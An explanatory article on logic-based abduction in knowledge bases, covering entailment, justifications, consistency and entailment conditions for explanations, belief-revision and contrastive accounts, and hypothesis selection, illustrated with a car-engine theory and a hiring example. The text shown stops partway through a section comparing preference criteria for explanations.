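# Abductive explanation in knowledge bases, and skeptical and credulous entailment

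## What is a knowledge base, and when does it entail a query?

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. A mechanic who sees the temperature gauge in the red and thinks of low oil reasons this way. In logic and artificial intelligence, a knowledge base is a system's stock of facts and rules. When an observation does not follow from the knowledge base, an abductive explanation is a hypothesis that is compatible with the knowledge base and makes the observation follow once added. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on how "follow" is defined. Besides diagnosis, *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) lists several later uses of abduction: accounting for the output of opaque machine-learning classifiers, explaining why an expected conclusion is missing, and suggesting how to fill gaps in incomplete data.

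A knowledge base is a set of formulas that a system takes to be true. Some may be false, but that does not change what follows from them. A query is a formula that someone asks about. Looking it up in the stored set is usually not enough. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a medical example in their lecture slides on knowledge representation. A patient is allergic to one medication, and anybody allergic to that medication is also allergic to a second one. A doctor who only searched the stored formulas would find no reason to avoid prescribing the second medication, because no formula links it to this patient. But the two formulas together imply that the patient is allergic to it. Brachman and Levesque call the stored formulas explicit knowledge and everything that follows from them implicit knowledge.

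### Formulas, models and a car engine

The simplest formulas are atoms such as "low oil", which are either true or false and have no inner structure. We build larger formulas from them with the connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\rightarrow$ (if-then). An if-then formula is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. It carries no information about causes or time, even if the person who wrote it had a cause in mind.

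Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob, two computer scientists, used a small theory of a car engine in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (1995), and it will serve as the running example. It has six atoms. Four name faults: rich mixture (too much fuel for the air), lean mixture (too little), low oil and low water. The other two, high fuel consumption and overheating, name symptoms. The theory consists of five formulas:

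| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The mixture is not both rich and lean. | $\neg(\text{rich mixture} \wedge \text{lean mixture})$ |
| If the mixture is rich, fuel consumption is high. | $\text{rich mixture} \rightarrow \text{high fuel consumption}$ |
| If the mixture is lean, the engine overheats. | $\text{lean mixture} \rightarrow \text{overheating}$ |
| If the oil is low, the engine overheats. | $\text{low oil} \rightarrow \text{overheating}$ |
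| If the water is low, the engine overheats. | $\text{low water} \rightarrow \text{overheating}$ |

Six atoms can be assigned true or false in $2^6 = 64$ ways. A model of a knowledge base is an assignment that makes all its formulas true, and the car-engine theory has 23 models: ten in which the mixture is normal, five in which it is rich and eight in which it is lean. One model makes all six atoms false, describing a healthy engine. Another makes only "overheating" true. The engine can overheat without any of the three faults because the arrows run only from fault to symptom, and none of the five formulas requires an overheating engine to have a fault.

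A knowledge base is consistent if it has at least one model. The car-engine theory plainly is.

### Entailment

A knowledge base $K$ entails a query $q$, written $K \models q$, when $q$ is true in every model of $K$. We also say that $q$ follows from $K$.

For instance, the car-engine theory entails that an engine with a rich mixture has high fuel consumption and does not have a lean mixture:

$$\text{rich mixture} \rightarrow (\text{high fuel consumption} \wedge \neg\,\text{lean mixture})$$

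The if-then formula is true in all 23 models. If "rich mixture" is false in a model, the formula is true automatically. If "rich mixture" is true, the second formula in the table forces "high fuel consumption" to be true and the first forces "lean mixture" to be false, so the if-then formula is again true.

The theory does not entail "overheating", because it has a model in which the engine is healthy. It does not entail "not overheating" either, because it also has a model in which the engine overheats for no listed reason. A query that the theory does not entail may therefore still be true. Abduction applies to queries that the theory leaves open in this way.

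Many programs test for entailment in a second way: they add the negation of the query and check whether any model is left. If none is, the query follows. A puzzle from Brachman and Levesque shows how different the two tests can feel. Three blocks stand in a stack, the top one green and the bottom one not green. Is there a green block directly on top of a block that is not green? In the first test, we consider both possibilities for the middle block. If it is green, it sits on the non-green bottom block. If it is not, the green top block sits on it. The answer is yes in both cases, though we can't tell which pair of blocks makes it true. In the second test, we suppose that no green block sits on a non-green one. Then the middle block must be green because the top one is, and the bottom block must be green because the middle one is, which contradicts what we know about the bottom block.

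People tend to read more into a formula than it states. Brachman and Levesque point out that "Fido is a dog" does not entail "Fido is a mammal", because a program has no access to what the words mean, and under some interpretations dogs are not mammals. To get the entailment, somebody has to add the rule that all dogs are mammals. Likewise, if arbitrary letters replaced the six atoms in the engine example, the same conclusions would follow. A mechanic's knowledge of oil affects those conclusions only if the five formulas include it.

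By this definition, a knowledge base with no models entails every query, which matters a good deal for abduction. For example, adding both "rich mixture" and "lean mixture" to the car-engine theory leaves it with no models, because the first formula in the table forbids the combination. Entailment fails only if some model makes the query false, so the enlarged knowledge base entails "low water", "not low water", and every other query.

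Ordinary steps of inference give the same result, so it doesn't depend only on how logicians treat the word "every". The enlarged knowledge base contains "rich mixture", from which "rich mixture or low water" follows. It also entails "not rich mixture", because the mixture is lean and cannot be both. That rules out the first half of the "or" and leaves "low water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, though it is now named after C. I. Lewis. Logicians call a logic explosive if any contradiction entails everything. Stored data often contain contradictions, through typing mistakes or because several sources feed one system, and an explosive logic then returns spurious answers to queries unrelated to the contradiction.

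### More formulas, and rules with exceptions

Ordinary entailment is monotonic, which means that adding formulas never removes a conclusion. Formally, if $K \models q$, then $K \cup K' \models q$ for any set of formulas $K'$. This holds because a new formula can only eliminate models, and a query that was true in all the old models is true in all that remain. For example, adding "low oil" to the car-engine theory reduces its models from 23 to ten, and "overheating" is true in all ten, so it remains entailed whatever else is added. Even if an addition contradicts the theory, "overheating" is still entailed, because no models remain and every formula then follows.

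Much everyday knowledge does not behave like this, because its rules have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the field's standard example, a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so we conclude that Tweety flies when we hear that it is a bird, and withdraw the conclusion when we hear that it is a penguin. Suppose we write this knowledge in ordinary logic as "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies". If we add "Tweety is a penguin", it follows both that Tweety flies and that it does not, so the knowledge base is inconsistent and entails every query. Writing the exception into the rule ("all birds that are not penguins fly") restores consistency, but then we can't conclude that an ordinary bird flies until we have established that it is not a penguin, a kiwi or any other exception in the rule.

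Non-monotonic logics allow rules that only usually hold, and conclusions that can be withdrawn when new information is added. In Tweety's case, most of them let the rule about penguins override the rule about birds because it is more specific. When two rules conflict and neither takes priority, such a logic may assign a knowledge base several acceptable sets of conclusions, which Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020) call belief sets in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*. There is then more than one possible meaning of "follows".

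An abductive conclusion can be retracted even when the underlying logic is monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees wet streets and infers rain, then remembers that it is street-cleaning day and notices that the rooftops are dry. The person gives up the assumption that it rained but keeps the rule that rain makes streets wet.

### Horn rules, ontologies and facts

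All five car-engine formulas are Horn rules, named after the logician Alfred Horn. A Horn rule is an if-then rule whose condition is a conjunction of atoms and whose conclusion is at most one atom. Four of the formulas have one atom on each side of the arrow. The fifth, "if rich and lean, then contradiction", has no atom in its conclusion and forbids a mixture that is both rich and lean. A bare fact such as "low oil" counts as a Horn rule with no condition.

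The restriction makes reasoning fast. A program starts with the facts, applies every rule whose condition they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new appears. Given "rich mixture" and "low water", it adds "high fuel consumption" and "overheating" and then stops. The rule against a mixture that is both rich and lean never applies, so the knowledge base is consistent, and these four atoms are the only ones it entails. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the knowledge base, which no known method guarantees for unrestricted propositional logic.

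A Horn rule cannot have an "or" in its conclusion, so "If the engine overheats, then the mixture is lean or the oil is low or the water is low" is not a Horn rule. Adding it would change the theory considerably, because overheating would then entail that at least one of the three faults is present.

Larger knowledge bases describe many individuals at once, and atoms without inner structure no longer suffice. Description logics, the family of logics behind the web standard OWL, speak of individuals, the classes they belong to and the relations between them. A model is now a collection of objects together with a reading for each name, class and relation, and the definitions of consistency and entailment carry over word for word. A description-logic knowledge base has two parts. The ontology holds the general rules, and the other part holds facts about named individuals, much as a database does.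 (Specialists call the parts TBox and ABox. Some authors use "ontology" for the two together.)

Koopmann, in *Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies*, builds a small example about a university. The facts are that course xb_214 has a topic in botany, that it takes place in the Ernst garden and that the Ernst garden is a botanical garden. The ontology includes these rules:

- Botany is a lecture topic, and anything with a lecture topic is a lecture.
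- Every location of a lecture is on campus or off campus.
- Botanical gardens are not on campus.
- An off-campus lecture is a lecture with an off-campus location.

The first line implies that xb_214 is a lecture. So the Ernst garden is either on campus or off campus, and it is not on campus because it is a botanical garden. It is therefore off campus, and xb_214 is an off-campus lecture, although no stored fact mentions a lecture or a campus. The rule about locations has an "or" in its conclusion, so this knowledge base is not limited to Horn rules.

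A fact missing from such a knowledge base is unknown. An ordinary database would treat it as false.

### Three questions

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a knowledge base with four rules and six facts. The rules are that a company hires anyone who is qualified and an AI expert, that anyone who publishes in an AI field is an AI expert, that anyone who works in an AI field is also an AI expert, and that anyone who publishes in a theoretical field is a theorist. The facts are that Alice is qualified, Bob is qualified, Alice publishes in machine learning, machine learning is an AI field, Bob publishes in pure mathematics, and pure mathematics is a theoretical field. The query "Alice is hired" follows from this knowledge base, but "Bob is hired" does not. For a query that follows, one can ask which part of the knowledge base makes it follow,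 and for one that does not, what would have to be added.

The answer to the second question is a justification, which is a part of the knowledge base that entails the query and contains no smaller part that also entails it. For Alice, the justification consists of five of the ten formulas: the hiring rule, the rule about publishing in AI, and the facts that she is qualified, that she publishes in machine learning, and that machine learning is an AI field. It leaves out Bob's details and the rule about working in AI.

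Justifications are useful in large knowledge bases. An older version of SNOMED CT, a medical terminology of around 300,000 formulas, entailed the false claim that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. Koopmann describes a simple way to find the formulas responsible for an entailment. The method goes through the formulas one at a time and deletes each one whose removal leaves the entailment intact. The remaining formulas form a justification, and finding it takes one entailment test per formula.

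That finds one justification, but there may be many. If the oil and the water are both low, "overheating" has two, one through each fault. Koopmann constructs chains of rules with two routes from each link to the next, so that $3n$ formulas yield $2^n$ justifications for a single conclusion. With thirty links, 90 formulas yield more than a billion. An inconsistent knowledge base has justifications too, and they can show where the contradiction lies. In the engine whose mixture is both rich and lean, one justification for "low water" consists of those two facts and the formula that rules out having both, none of which concerns water.

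The query "Bob is hired" has no justification because it does not follow from the knowledge base. A model in which all ten formulas are true and Bob is not hired proves this, but it doesn't show Bob what is missing. In abduction, we look for the missing part outside the knowledge base. Adding any one of "Bob publishes in machine learning", "Bob works in machine learning" or "Bob is an AI expert" would make the query follow. For the engine, adding any one of "lean mixture", "low oil" or "low water" makes "overheating" follow.

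However, an addition can make the query follow without explaining it. For example, adding "Bob is hired" makes "Bob is hired" follow. Adding both "low oil" and "not low oil" makes "high fuel consumption" follow, even in a theory where oil has no bearing on fuel, because contradictions entail everything.

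## What must a hypothesis satisfy to explain a query?

A hypothesis is a set of formulas that someone proposes to add to a knowledge base. A hypothesis $S$ is an abductive explanation of a query $q$ in a knowledge base $K$ when

1. $K \cup S$ is consistent, and
2. $K \cup S \models q$.

The first condition excludes contradictory hypotheses, such as "low oil" together with "not low oil". Neither condition excludes the query itself as a hypothesis, so that case needs separate treatment.

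The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema. Someone observes a surprising fact C, but "if A were true, C would be a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Entailment is a strict reading of "a matter of course", and the consistency condition excludes any A we already know to be false.

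Peirce also held that abduction is the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so whoever draws the inference must have thought of A beforehand. The two conditions above are limited in the same way, because they only test a hypothesis that a person or program has already produced.

In artificial intelligence, the definition grew out of Levesque's (1989) question, in *A Knowledge-Level Account of Abduction*, about what it would take for someone to believe a formula that they do not yet believe. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Explanation and Diagnosis*, contrast abduction with deduction. Given "if p then q", deduction goes from p to q, while abduction goes from q back to p, because p would be one way for q to be true.

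### The car engine, subset by subset

Suppose a driver complains that the car uses too much fuel and overheats, so the query is "high fuel consumption and overheating". A hypothesis is any subset of the four faults in the car-engine theory (rich mixture, lean mixture, low oil and low water), so there are $2^4 = 16$ hypotheses, including the empty one. Each cell of the table shows which symptoms follow when we add the faults in its row and column to the theory.

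| | No oil or water fault | Low oil | Low water | Low oil, low water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mixture fault** | neither | overheating | overheating | overheating |
| **Rich mixture** | high fuel consumption | both | both | both |
| **Lean mixture** | overheating | overheating | overheating | overheating |
| **Rich and lean mixture** | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

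Four of the 16 hypotheses are inconsistent with the theory, nine are consistent but do not entail both symptoms, and three are explanations:

- rich mixture and low oil
- rich mixture and low water
- rich mixture, low oil and low water

All three hypotheses contain "rich mixture", because no other fault leads to high fuel consumption. Leaving a fault out of a hypothesis does not rule out the fault, so "rich mixture and low oil" is compatible with the water also being low.

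Without the consistency condition, the four hypotheses in the bottom row would also count, making seven explanations. One of them, "rich mixture and lean mixture", would explain "the engine does not overheat" as well as it explains the query, because the theory rules out the combination. It still looks plausible, since the rich mixture accounts for the fuel consumption and the lean mixture for the overheating, each by an ordinary rule, without using the principle that a contradiction entails everything.

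Without the entailment condition, all 12 consistent hypotheses would count as explanations, including the empty one. "Low oil" would then explain high fuel consumption, though no rule connects them. A weaker condition, that the hypothesis be compatible with the symptoms, would still admit all 12, because this theory doesn't rule out an engine overheating or using a lot of fuel for some unlisted reason.

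Both conditions apply to the knowledge base and the hypothesis together, which gives odd results in some cases. If the knowledge base is inconsistent, no query has an explanation, because no addition can make the knowledge base consistent. A query that the knowledge base refutes also has no explanation. If the knowledge base is consistent and already entails the query, every hypothesis consistent with the knowledge base explains the query, including the empty one. For example, once the driver has told us that the oil is low, "rich mixture" counts as an explanation of the overheating.

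Explanations also depend on what else the hypothesis must explain. The textbook section *Abduction* gives a small knowledge base in which either tampering or fire sets off an alarm, and fire also produces smoke. Either one explains the alarm. If the query is "alarm and smoke", tampering alone doesn't explain the smoke. Fire explains both, so we no longer have a reason to suspect tampering. However, tampering and fire together are still consistent with the knowledge base and, with it, entail the query. In ordinary logic, adding any consistent assumption to an explanation gives another explanation, so we need a further condition, minimality, to exclude unnecessary assumptions.

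### The query as its own explanation

If a query is consistent with the knowledge base, adding the query itself satisfies both conditions, which makes it the trivial explanation. If the query is inconsistent with the knowledge base, nothing explains it, because any explanation would give us a model of the knowledge base in which the query is true. So when any formula may serve as a hypothesis, a query has an explanation exactly when it is consistent with the knowledge base. As Mahmood and colleagues point out, an explanation then always exists in $\mathcal{EL}$, a simple description logic that cannot express contradictions.

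The trivial explanation "high fuel consumption and overheating" is missing from the engine table only because we built our hypotheses from faults. Brachman and Levesque likewise recommend that explanations use a vocabulary fixed in advance, such as the names of diseases, so that "sore elbow" cannot explain a sore elbow. They leave open whether "sore joints", which entails "sore elbow" in their example, is a suitable explanation. A doctor looking for a disease would want to know why the joints are sore.

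Requiring only that the hypothesis differ from the query would be less effective, because it would still allow "the engine overheats and the car is red", which explains the overheating no better than "the engine overheats" does.

Sometimes the trivial explanation is the right one. In another example from *Abduction*, influenza and smoking each cause bronchitis, bronchitis causes wheezing, and nobody is both a smoker and a non-smoker. The hypothesis set contains "smokes", "non-smoker", "influenza" and "infection". For a patient who wheezes and does not smoke, the only explanation without superfluous parts is "influenza and non-smoker". Influenza explains the wheezing, but "non-smoker" can only be explained by itself, because no rule has it as a conclusion. Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, argue that any model must leave some facts without a cause. For example,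 a model may explain wet grass by rain but contain no explanation for the rain except that it rained. They would therefore keep trivial explanations in the definition and let each application decide when to suppress them.

### Why logic alone does not single out "hepatitis"

Levesque defines explanation relative to a model of belief. A formula $S$ explains $q$ for someone who believes that $S$ implies $q$ and does not believe that $S$ is false. If people believed everything that follows from their knowledge base, this would be the definition we already have:

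$$K \models (S \rightarrow q) \quad \text{and} \quad K \not\models \neg S$$

Here $S$ stands for the conjunction of the formulas in the hypothesis. The models of $K \cup S$ are the models of $K$ in which $S$ is true. So $q$ is true in all of them exactly when $K$ entails $S \rightarrow q$, and at least one such model exists exactly when $K$ does not entail $\neg S$.

Real reasoners do not believe everything that follows from what they know, so Levesque lets explanations depend on the notion of belief used. Suppose someone has learned that hepatitis inflames the liver and that an inflamed liver causes jaundice, but has never combined these facts. On a limited notion of belief, this person believes both rules without believing that hepatitis causes jaundice, so "inflamed liver" explains jaundice for them but "hepatitis" does not. They can still reach hepatitis in a second step, by asking what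 would explain the inflamed liver. Levesque proved a general link of this kind between limited and unlimited belief. Limited belief also makes explanations easier to compute in some cases.

Even with unlimited belief, the definition admits too many explanations. In Levesque's example, a doctor would want "hepatitis" as the explanation of a symptom such as jaundice. Given a rule that hepatitis causes jaundice, "hepatitis" qualifies, but so does the stronger formula "hepatitis and a headache". If an X-ray has ruled out a broken arm, the weaker formula "hepatitis or a broken arm" also qualifies, because eliminating the broken arm leaves hepatitis.

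Levesque argued that we cannot single out "hepatitis" from these explanations by logic alone. If we prefer the logically weakest explanation because it assumes least, we always get the query itself, since every explanation implies the query given the knowledge base. Preferring the strongest doesn't help either, because we can keep adding details until the hypothesis settles the truth of every atom in the language. "Hepatitis" lies between these extremes, and its logical strength doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

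He solved this by looking at how the formula is written. A literal is an atom or the negation of an atom, and one explanation is simpler than another if its literals are a proper subset of the other's. "Hepatitis" has one literal. "Hepatitis and a headache" and "hepatitis or a broken arm" each have that literal and one more, so "hepatitis" is simpler than both, although one is logically stronger and the other weaker.

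The criterion does not remove the trivial explanation. "Jaundice" also has only one literal, and neither "jaundice" nor "hepatitis" contains the other. Brachman and Levesque show the same thing with a knowledge base of three rules:

- If p, q and r, then g.
- If q but not p, then g.
- If r but not q, then g.

The simplest explanations of g are "q and not p", "r", and g itself. "r" is enough because the three rules together cover every case in which r is true. Because simplicity alone does not rule out g as its own explanation, Brachman and Levesque also restrict the vocabulary an explanation may use.

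A syntactic criterion also depends on the choice of words. If a hospital has a single code for "hepatitis with headache", that diagnosis becomes one literal and is as simple as "hepatitis" by this measure. Some dependence of this kind seems hard to avoid, since logical strength doesn't help.

### Entailment without explanation

A hypothesis that makes a query follow often doesn't explain it. Levesque uses a child's age to show that one fact can imply another without explaining it. A child who is four, for instance, is under ten. By the definition, being four explains being under ten, but it only states the age more precisely.

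The definition can also get the direction of explanation wrong. In Brachman and Levesque's medical knowledge base, tennis elbow implies that the patient has a sore elbow and plays tennis. Tennis elbow is a good explanation of the sore elbow, but by the same two conditions it also explains why the patient plays tennis.

In the hiring example, Mahmood and colleagues also consider the stranger hypothesis that pure mathematics is an AI field. Bob publishes in pure mathematics, so he would become an AI expert, and because he is already qualified, the company would hire him. The hypothesis is consistent because nothing in the knowledge base prevents a field from being both theoretical and part of AI. It is therefore a correct abductive explanation of "Bob is hired", even though it is useless as advice to Bob.

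According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any philosophers of science now think that entailment is sufficient for explanation. Frankfurt objected that Peirce's schema can hardly select the hypotheses worth testing, because infinitely many may account for a given fact. The encyclopedia replies that the schema's phrase "a matter of course" may require more than entailment, in which case only a handful of hypotheses might qualify. This reply is not available to the logical definition, which requires only entailment.

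Requiring a hypothesis to entail the query can also be too strict. Boutilier and Becher point out that nearly all everyday explanations have exceptions. A sprinkler explains wet grass, but "the sprinkler was on" does not entail "the grass is wet", because a tarpaulin may have covered the lawn or the water pressure may have dropped. As with Tweety the bird, writing the exceptions into the rule doesn't help, because nobody can list them all. Boutilier and Becher borrow another example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Jim's close contact with his brother, who has measles, explains why Jim caught it, though many people have such contact and stay healthy.

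### Explanation as a change of belief

Boutilier and Becher also objected that the deductive definition allows no explanation for observations that contradict our expectations, which are the ones that most need explaining. If the knowledge base contains "the grass is not wet", no consistent addition can entail that the grass is wet. They proposed revising beliefs instead of only adding to them.

An agent (a person or a program) can be described by a ranking of possible worlds from more to less plausible, where a world settles the truth of every atom. The agent believes whatever is true in all of its most plausible worlds. When it accepts a new formula $A$, it believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds where $A$ is true. If $A$ contradicts its old beliefs, it gives some of them up and keeps the rest, so it doesn't end up believing every formula. With a suitable ranking,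 this agrees with the standard theory of belief revision by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

Write $A \Rightarrow B$ if $B$ is true in all the most plausible worlds in which $A$ is true. In other words, the agent would believe $B$ if it came to believe $A$. Then $A$ explains $B$ for the agent when three conditions hold:

- *Same status.* The agent believes both $A$ and $B$, or believes both to be false, or is undecided about both.
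- *Prediction.* $A \Rightarrow B$.
- *Absence.* $\neg B \Rightarrow \neg A$.

Suppose an agent believes that the grass is dry, it has not rained, the sprinkler is off and nothing covers the lawn. Rain explains wet grass, because the grass is wet in the most plausible worlds with rain. "Rain and a covered lawn" does not explain it, because the grass is dry in the most plausible worlds with both. Adding a detail to an explanation can therefore make it fail, which cannot happen with ordinary entailment as long as the result is consistent.

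The absence condition deals with queries that the agent already believes. Suppose the agent believes that it rained, that the sprinkler was off, that grass is green and that the grass is wet. Accepting something it already believes changes nothing, so all of its beliefs meet the prediction condition, and "grass is green" would explain why the grass is wet. If the agent then learned that the grass was dry after all, it would stop believing that it had rained, but it would not conclude that grass is some other colour or that the sprinkler had been on. Of the three candidates, only rain therefore meets the absence condition. Boutilier and Becher prove that the condition amounts to testing whether, once the agent suspends its belief that the grass is wet, accepting that it rained would restore that belief.

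The same-status requirement matters most when the agent is undecided. Someone who does not know whether the grass is wet, but is sure it has not rained, should not explain wet grass by rain. Learning that the grass is wet would contradict none of this person's beliefs, so the explanation should not contradict any either.

Boutilier and Becher also define a weaker kind of explanation, the "might explanation", which makes an observation possible without predicting it. For example, Fred has one supermarket nearby and two farther away, and we are surprised to see him at one of the distant ones. His dislike of the service at the nearby one is a might explanation, since he could equally have gone to the other distant one. An agent who accepts the explanation $A$ must not still believe that the observation $B$ is false.

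These changes correct the treatment of exceptions, surprising observations and queries already believed, but they do not recover the direction of causes. For the agent who believes that it rained and that the grass is wet, the wet grass also explains the rain, because the agent would give up either belief on losing the other. Boutilier and Becher acknowledge this and suggest that experiments could distinguish cause from effect, since wetting the grass by some other means does not make it rain. The changes also still allow trivial explanations, since $A \Rightarrow A$ always holds, and explanations with irrelevant additions, such as "the sprinkler was on and Fred's office door was open".

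Even more oddly, if a covered lawn is less plausible than rain, then "it rained or the lawn was covered" explains the wet grass, because it rained in the most plausible worlds where this statement is true. Boutilier and Becher leave such cases to the conventions of informative conversation. Their definition also needs a ranking of worlds by plausibility. A plain set of formulas does not supply one, so someone has to provide it, for example by stating what is normally the case.

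### Why Alice and not Bob?

People who ask for an explanation often have an alternative in mind. Bob, whom the company turned down, may want to know why it hired Alice instead of him. We could answer with a justification of "Alice is hired" and an abductive explanation of "Bob is hired". Mahmood and colleagues object that this gives Bob two separate explanations and leaves him to work out the difference. The two may even describe different routes to becoming an AI expert, for example if the first mentions that Alice publishes in machine learning and the second that Bob could have worked in machine learning.

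Mahmood and colleagues base their contrastive explanations on an account by the philosopher Peter Lipton. He holds that we explain why one thing happened instead of another by citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. In Mahmood and colleagues' terms, the fact is the statement that follows from the knowledge base, and the foil is the one that does not. The fact and the foil may concern two individuals and one class (Alice was hired, Bob was not) or one individual and two classes (Bob is a theorist and not an AI expert).

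To construct a contrastive explanation, we take a justification of the fact. We then choose an abductive explanation of the foil, add it to the knowledge base and take a justification of the foil there. For Alice and Bob, with the hypothesis that Bob publishes in machine learning, the two justifications are:

| Alice is hired | Bob is hired |
|---|---|
| the hiring rule | the hiring rule |
| the rule about publishing in AI | the rule about publishing in AI |
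| machine learning is an AI field | machine learning is an AI field |
| Alice is qualified | Bob is qualified |
| Alice publishes in machine learning | Bob publishes in machine learning (missing) |

Next we cross out whatever the two columns share. We remove the first three rows because their two entries are identical, and the fourth because its entries differ only in the name and are both true. The remainder has three parts: the formulas that matter only for the fact (Alice publishes in machine learning), the true formulas that matter only for the foil (none here), and the formulas missing for the foil (Bob publishes in machine learning).

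If we had chosen the hypothesis that Bob works in machine learning, both rules about becoming an AI expert would also have remained. Mahmood and colleagues prefer the explanation whose two sides are most alike. They count the formulas on each side that have no counterpart on the other. The count is zero for publishing and four for working in machine learning.

The contrast determines which part of Alice's justification Bob is told. Suppose a third candidate, Carl, publishes in machine learning but does not appear in the knowledge base as qualified. If Carl asks why the company hired Alice and not him, the answer is that Alice is qualified, even though her justification consists of the same five formulas as in Bob's case.

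Sometimes the foil conflicts with the knowledge base. If we add a rule that no theorist is an AI expert, Bob cannot become an AI expert without contradiction, because his publications make him a theorist. Only the trivial hypothesis "Bob is hired" is left. Like Boutilier and Becher, Mahmood and colleagues explain an excluded query by giving something up. They allow a hypothesis that contradicts the facts, and add a fourth part to the explanation that lists the facts to withdraw to restore consistency. Bob would learn that publishing in machine learning would have got him hired, but that it conflicts with his being a theorist.

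For comparisons between two individuals there is a shortcut. We take the justification for Alice, replace her name with Bob's throughout, and look up which of the resulting facts are missing. The two sides then match perfectly by construction. Mahmood and colleagues implemented this method and tried it on 41 publicly available knowledge bases, each with at most 10,000 formulas. They ran it five times on each, choosing the class and the two individuals automatically. The averages cover only facts about individuals, because the two sides share all their general rules:

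| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Facts in the part for the fact | 1.35 |
| True facts in the part for the foil | 0.35 |
| Facts missing for the foil | 1.00 |
| Running time | 392 milliseconds |
| Runs in which the missing facts caused a conflict | 4% |

The method is fast, with the slowest run taking just under four seconds, and its explanations are short, but these were easy cases. With little more than one fact on each side, even two separate explanations would not have been hard to compare. The fact and the foil also had few formulas in common (13.5% on average). It would take a user study to show whether people prefer contrastive explanations to plain justifications, and Mahmood and colleagues list one as future work.

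## Where do the candidate hypotheses come from, and which are preferred?

Whoever sets up an abduction problem also supplies a hypothesis set, which contains the formulas that an explanation may use, so that a query cannot serve as its own explanation. Logicians call these formulas abducibles. In the car-engine example, they are the four faults. An explanation must be a subset of the hypothesis set and also meet the consistency and entailment conditions.

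### Lists, open predicates and signatures

The simplest hypothesis set is a list of atoms. *Complexity of Abduction in the EL Family of Lightweight Description Logics* (Bienvenu, 2008) applies this idea to ontologies, where the list consists of class names. Allowing only names restricts us little, because we can define a name for a longer description in the ontology and put that name on the list.

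Logic programs offer another way. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, usually about individuals. Its rules define some of the predicates, and we can declare the others abducible. Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues (2014), in *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations*, give an example about computer security with three rules:

- Security is breached at a component if someone with an account makes an unauthorised access to it.
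- Staff have an account if they have completed their training and their clearance is current.
- Visitors have an account if the head of IT has approved it.

The program also records that Tom and Mary are staff, that Dan is a visitor and that Tom has completed his training. Now someone breaches security at the warehouse. The rules define "breach" and "account", which leaves unauthorised access, approval, training, clearance and staff or visitor status as abducibles. One explanation is that Tom made an unauthorised access and his clearance is current. An explanation in which Mary made the access also needs the assumption that she completed her training.

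In an ontology, restricting the vocabulary of hypotheses is often easier than listing the formulas they may contain. A signature is a set of names, and a hypothesis may contain any formula built from those names alone. *Signature-Based Abduction for Expressive Description Logics* (Koopmann, Del-Pinto and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a knowledge base about Ebola. The knowledge base defines an Ebola patient as a patient infected by Ebola. Anyone who has had contact with a bat carrying Ebola is an Ebola patient, and so is anyone infected by an Ebola patient. Patient 1 is known to have Ebola, and the observation to explain is that patient 2 has it too.

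Without a signature, "patient 2 is a patient and is infected by Ebola" explains the new case, although it only spells out the definition. Koopmann and colleagues therefore use a signature with only the names "Ebola bat", "contact with" and "infected". The remaining explanations are about how patient 2 caught the disease, for example from a bat or from patient 1.

### Taking a fault off the list

Suppose again that the car uses too much fuel and overheats. With all four faults on the list, this query has three explanations. The table shows what happens when we remove one fault from the list and leave the theory's five formulas unchanged.

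| Fault removed | Remaining explanations |
|---|---|
| Lean mixture | all three |
| Low oil | rich mixture and low water |
| Low water | rich mixture and low oil |
| Rich mixture | none |

Removing "lean mixture" from the list changes nothing, because a lean mixture cannot occur together with the rich one needed to explain the fuel consumption. All three explanations contain "rich mixture", so removing it leaves none. Adding "overheating" makes "rich mixture and overheating" an explanation, though the overheating half is trivial.

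A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. For this query, the four faults fall out as follows:

| Fault | Relevant? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Rich mixture | yes | yes |
| Low oil | yes | no |
| Low water | yes | no |
| Lean mixture | no | no |

A mechanic could act on this table before settling on one explanation. The mixture needs adjusting whichever explanation is correct, and the oil and water need checking.

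Relevance depends on which explanations we count, and Bienvenu counts only the preferred ones. For the simpler query "overheating", one explanation is "rich mixture and low oil", which makes "rich mixture" relevant even though it contributes nothing. If we count only explanations without superfluous members, "rich mixture" is no longer relevant. The necessary hypotheses stay the same, because every explanation contains one without superfluous members. If a query has no explanation, every hypothesis is necessary and none is relevant, so it helps to check first that an explanation exists.

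### Four ways to prefer one explanation to another

Eiter and Gottlob, who devised the car-engine theory, compared several criteria for choosing among explanations. The weakest, subset-minimality, accepts an explanation only if none of its proper subsets is also an explanation. This excludes "rich mixture, low oil and low water" and keeps the two pairs.

We can also prefer the explanations with the fewest hypotheses. These are always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation need not have the fewest. In the warehouse case, blaming Tom takes two assumptions, as does blaming Dan, while blaming Mary takes three. Mary's explanation is also subset-minimal, because it fails if we leave out any of its assumptions. Counting hypotheses rules it out only because nobody recorded her training.

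Counting also depends on which faults the list treats as single hypotheses. Suppose we add the fault "missed service" to the list, with rules that a missed service leads to a rich mixture and to low oil. This single hypothesis is then preferred to both pairs. Levesque's literal-based measure of simplicity has the same weakness.

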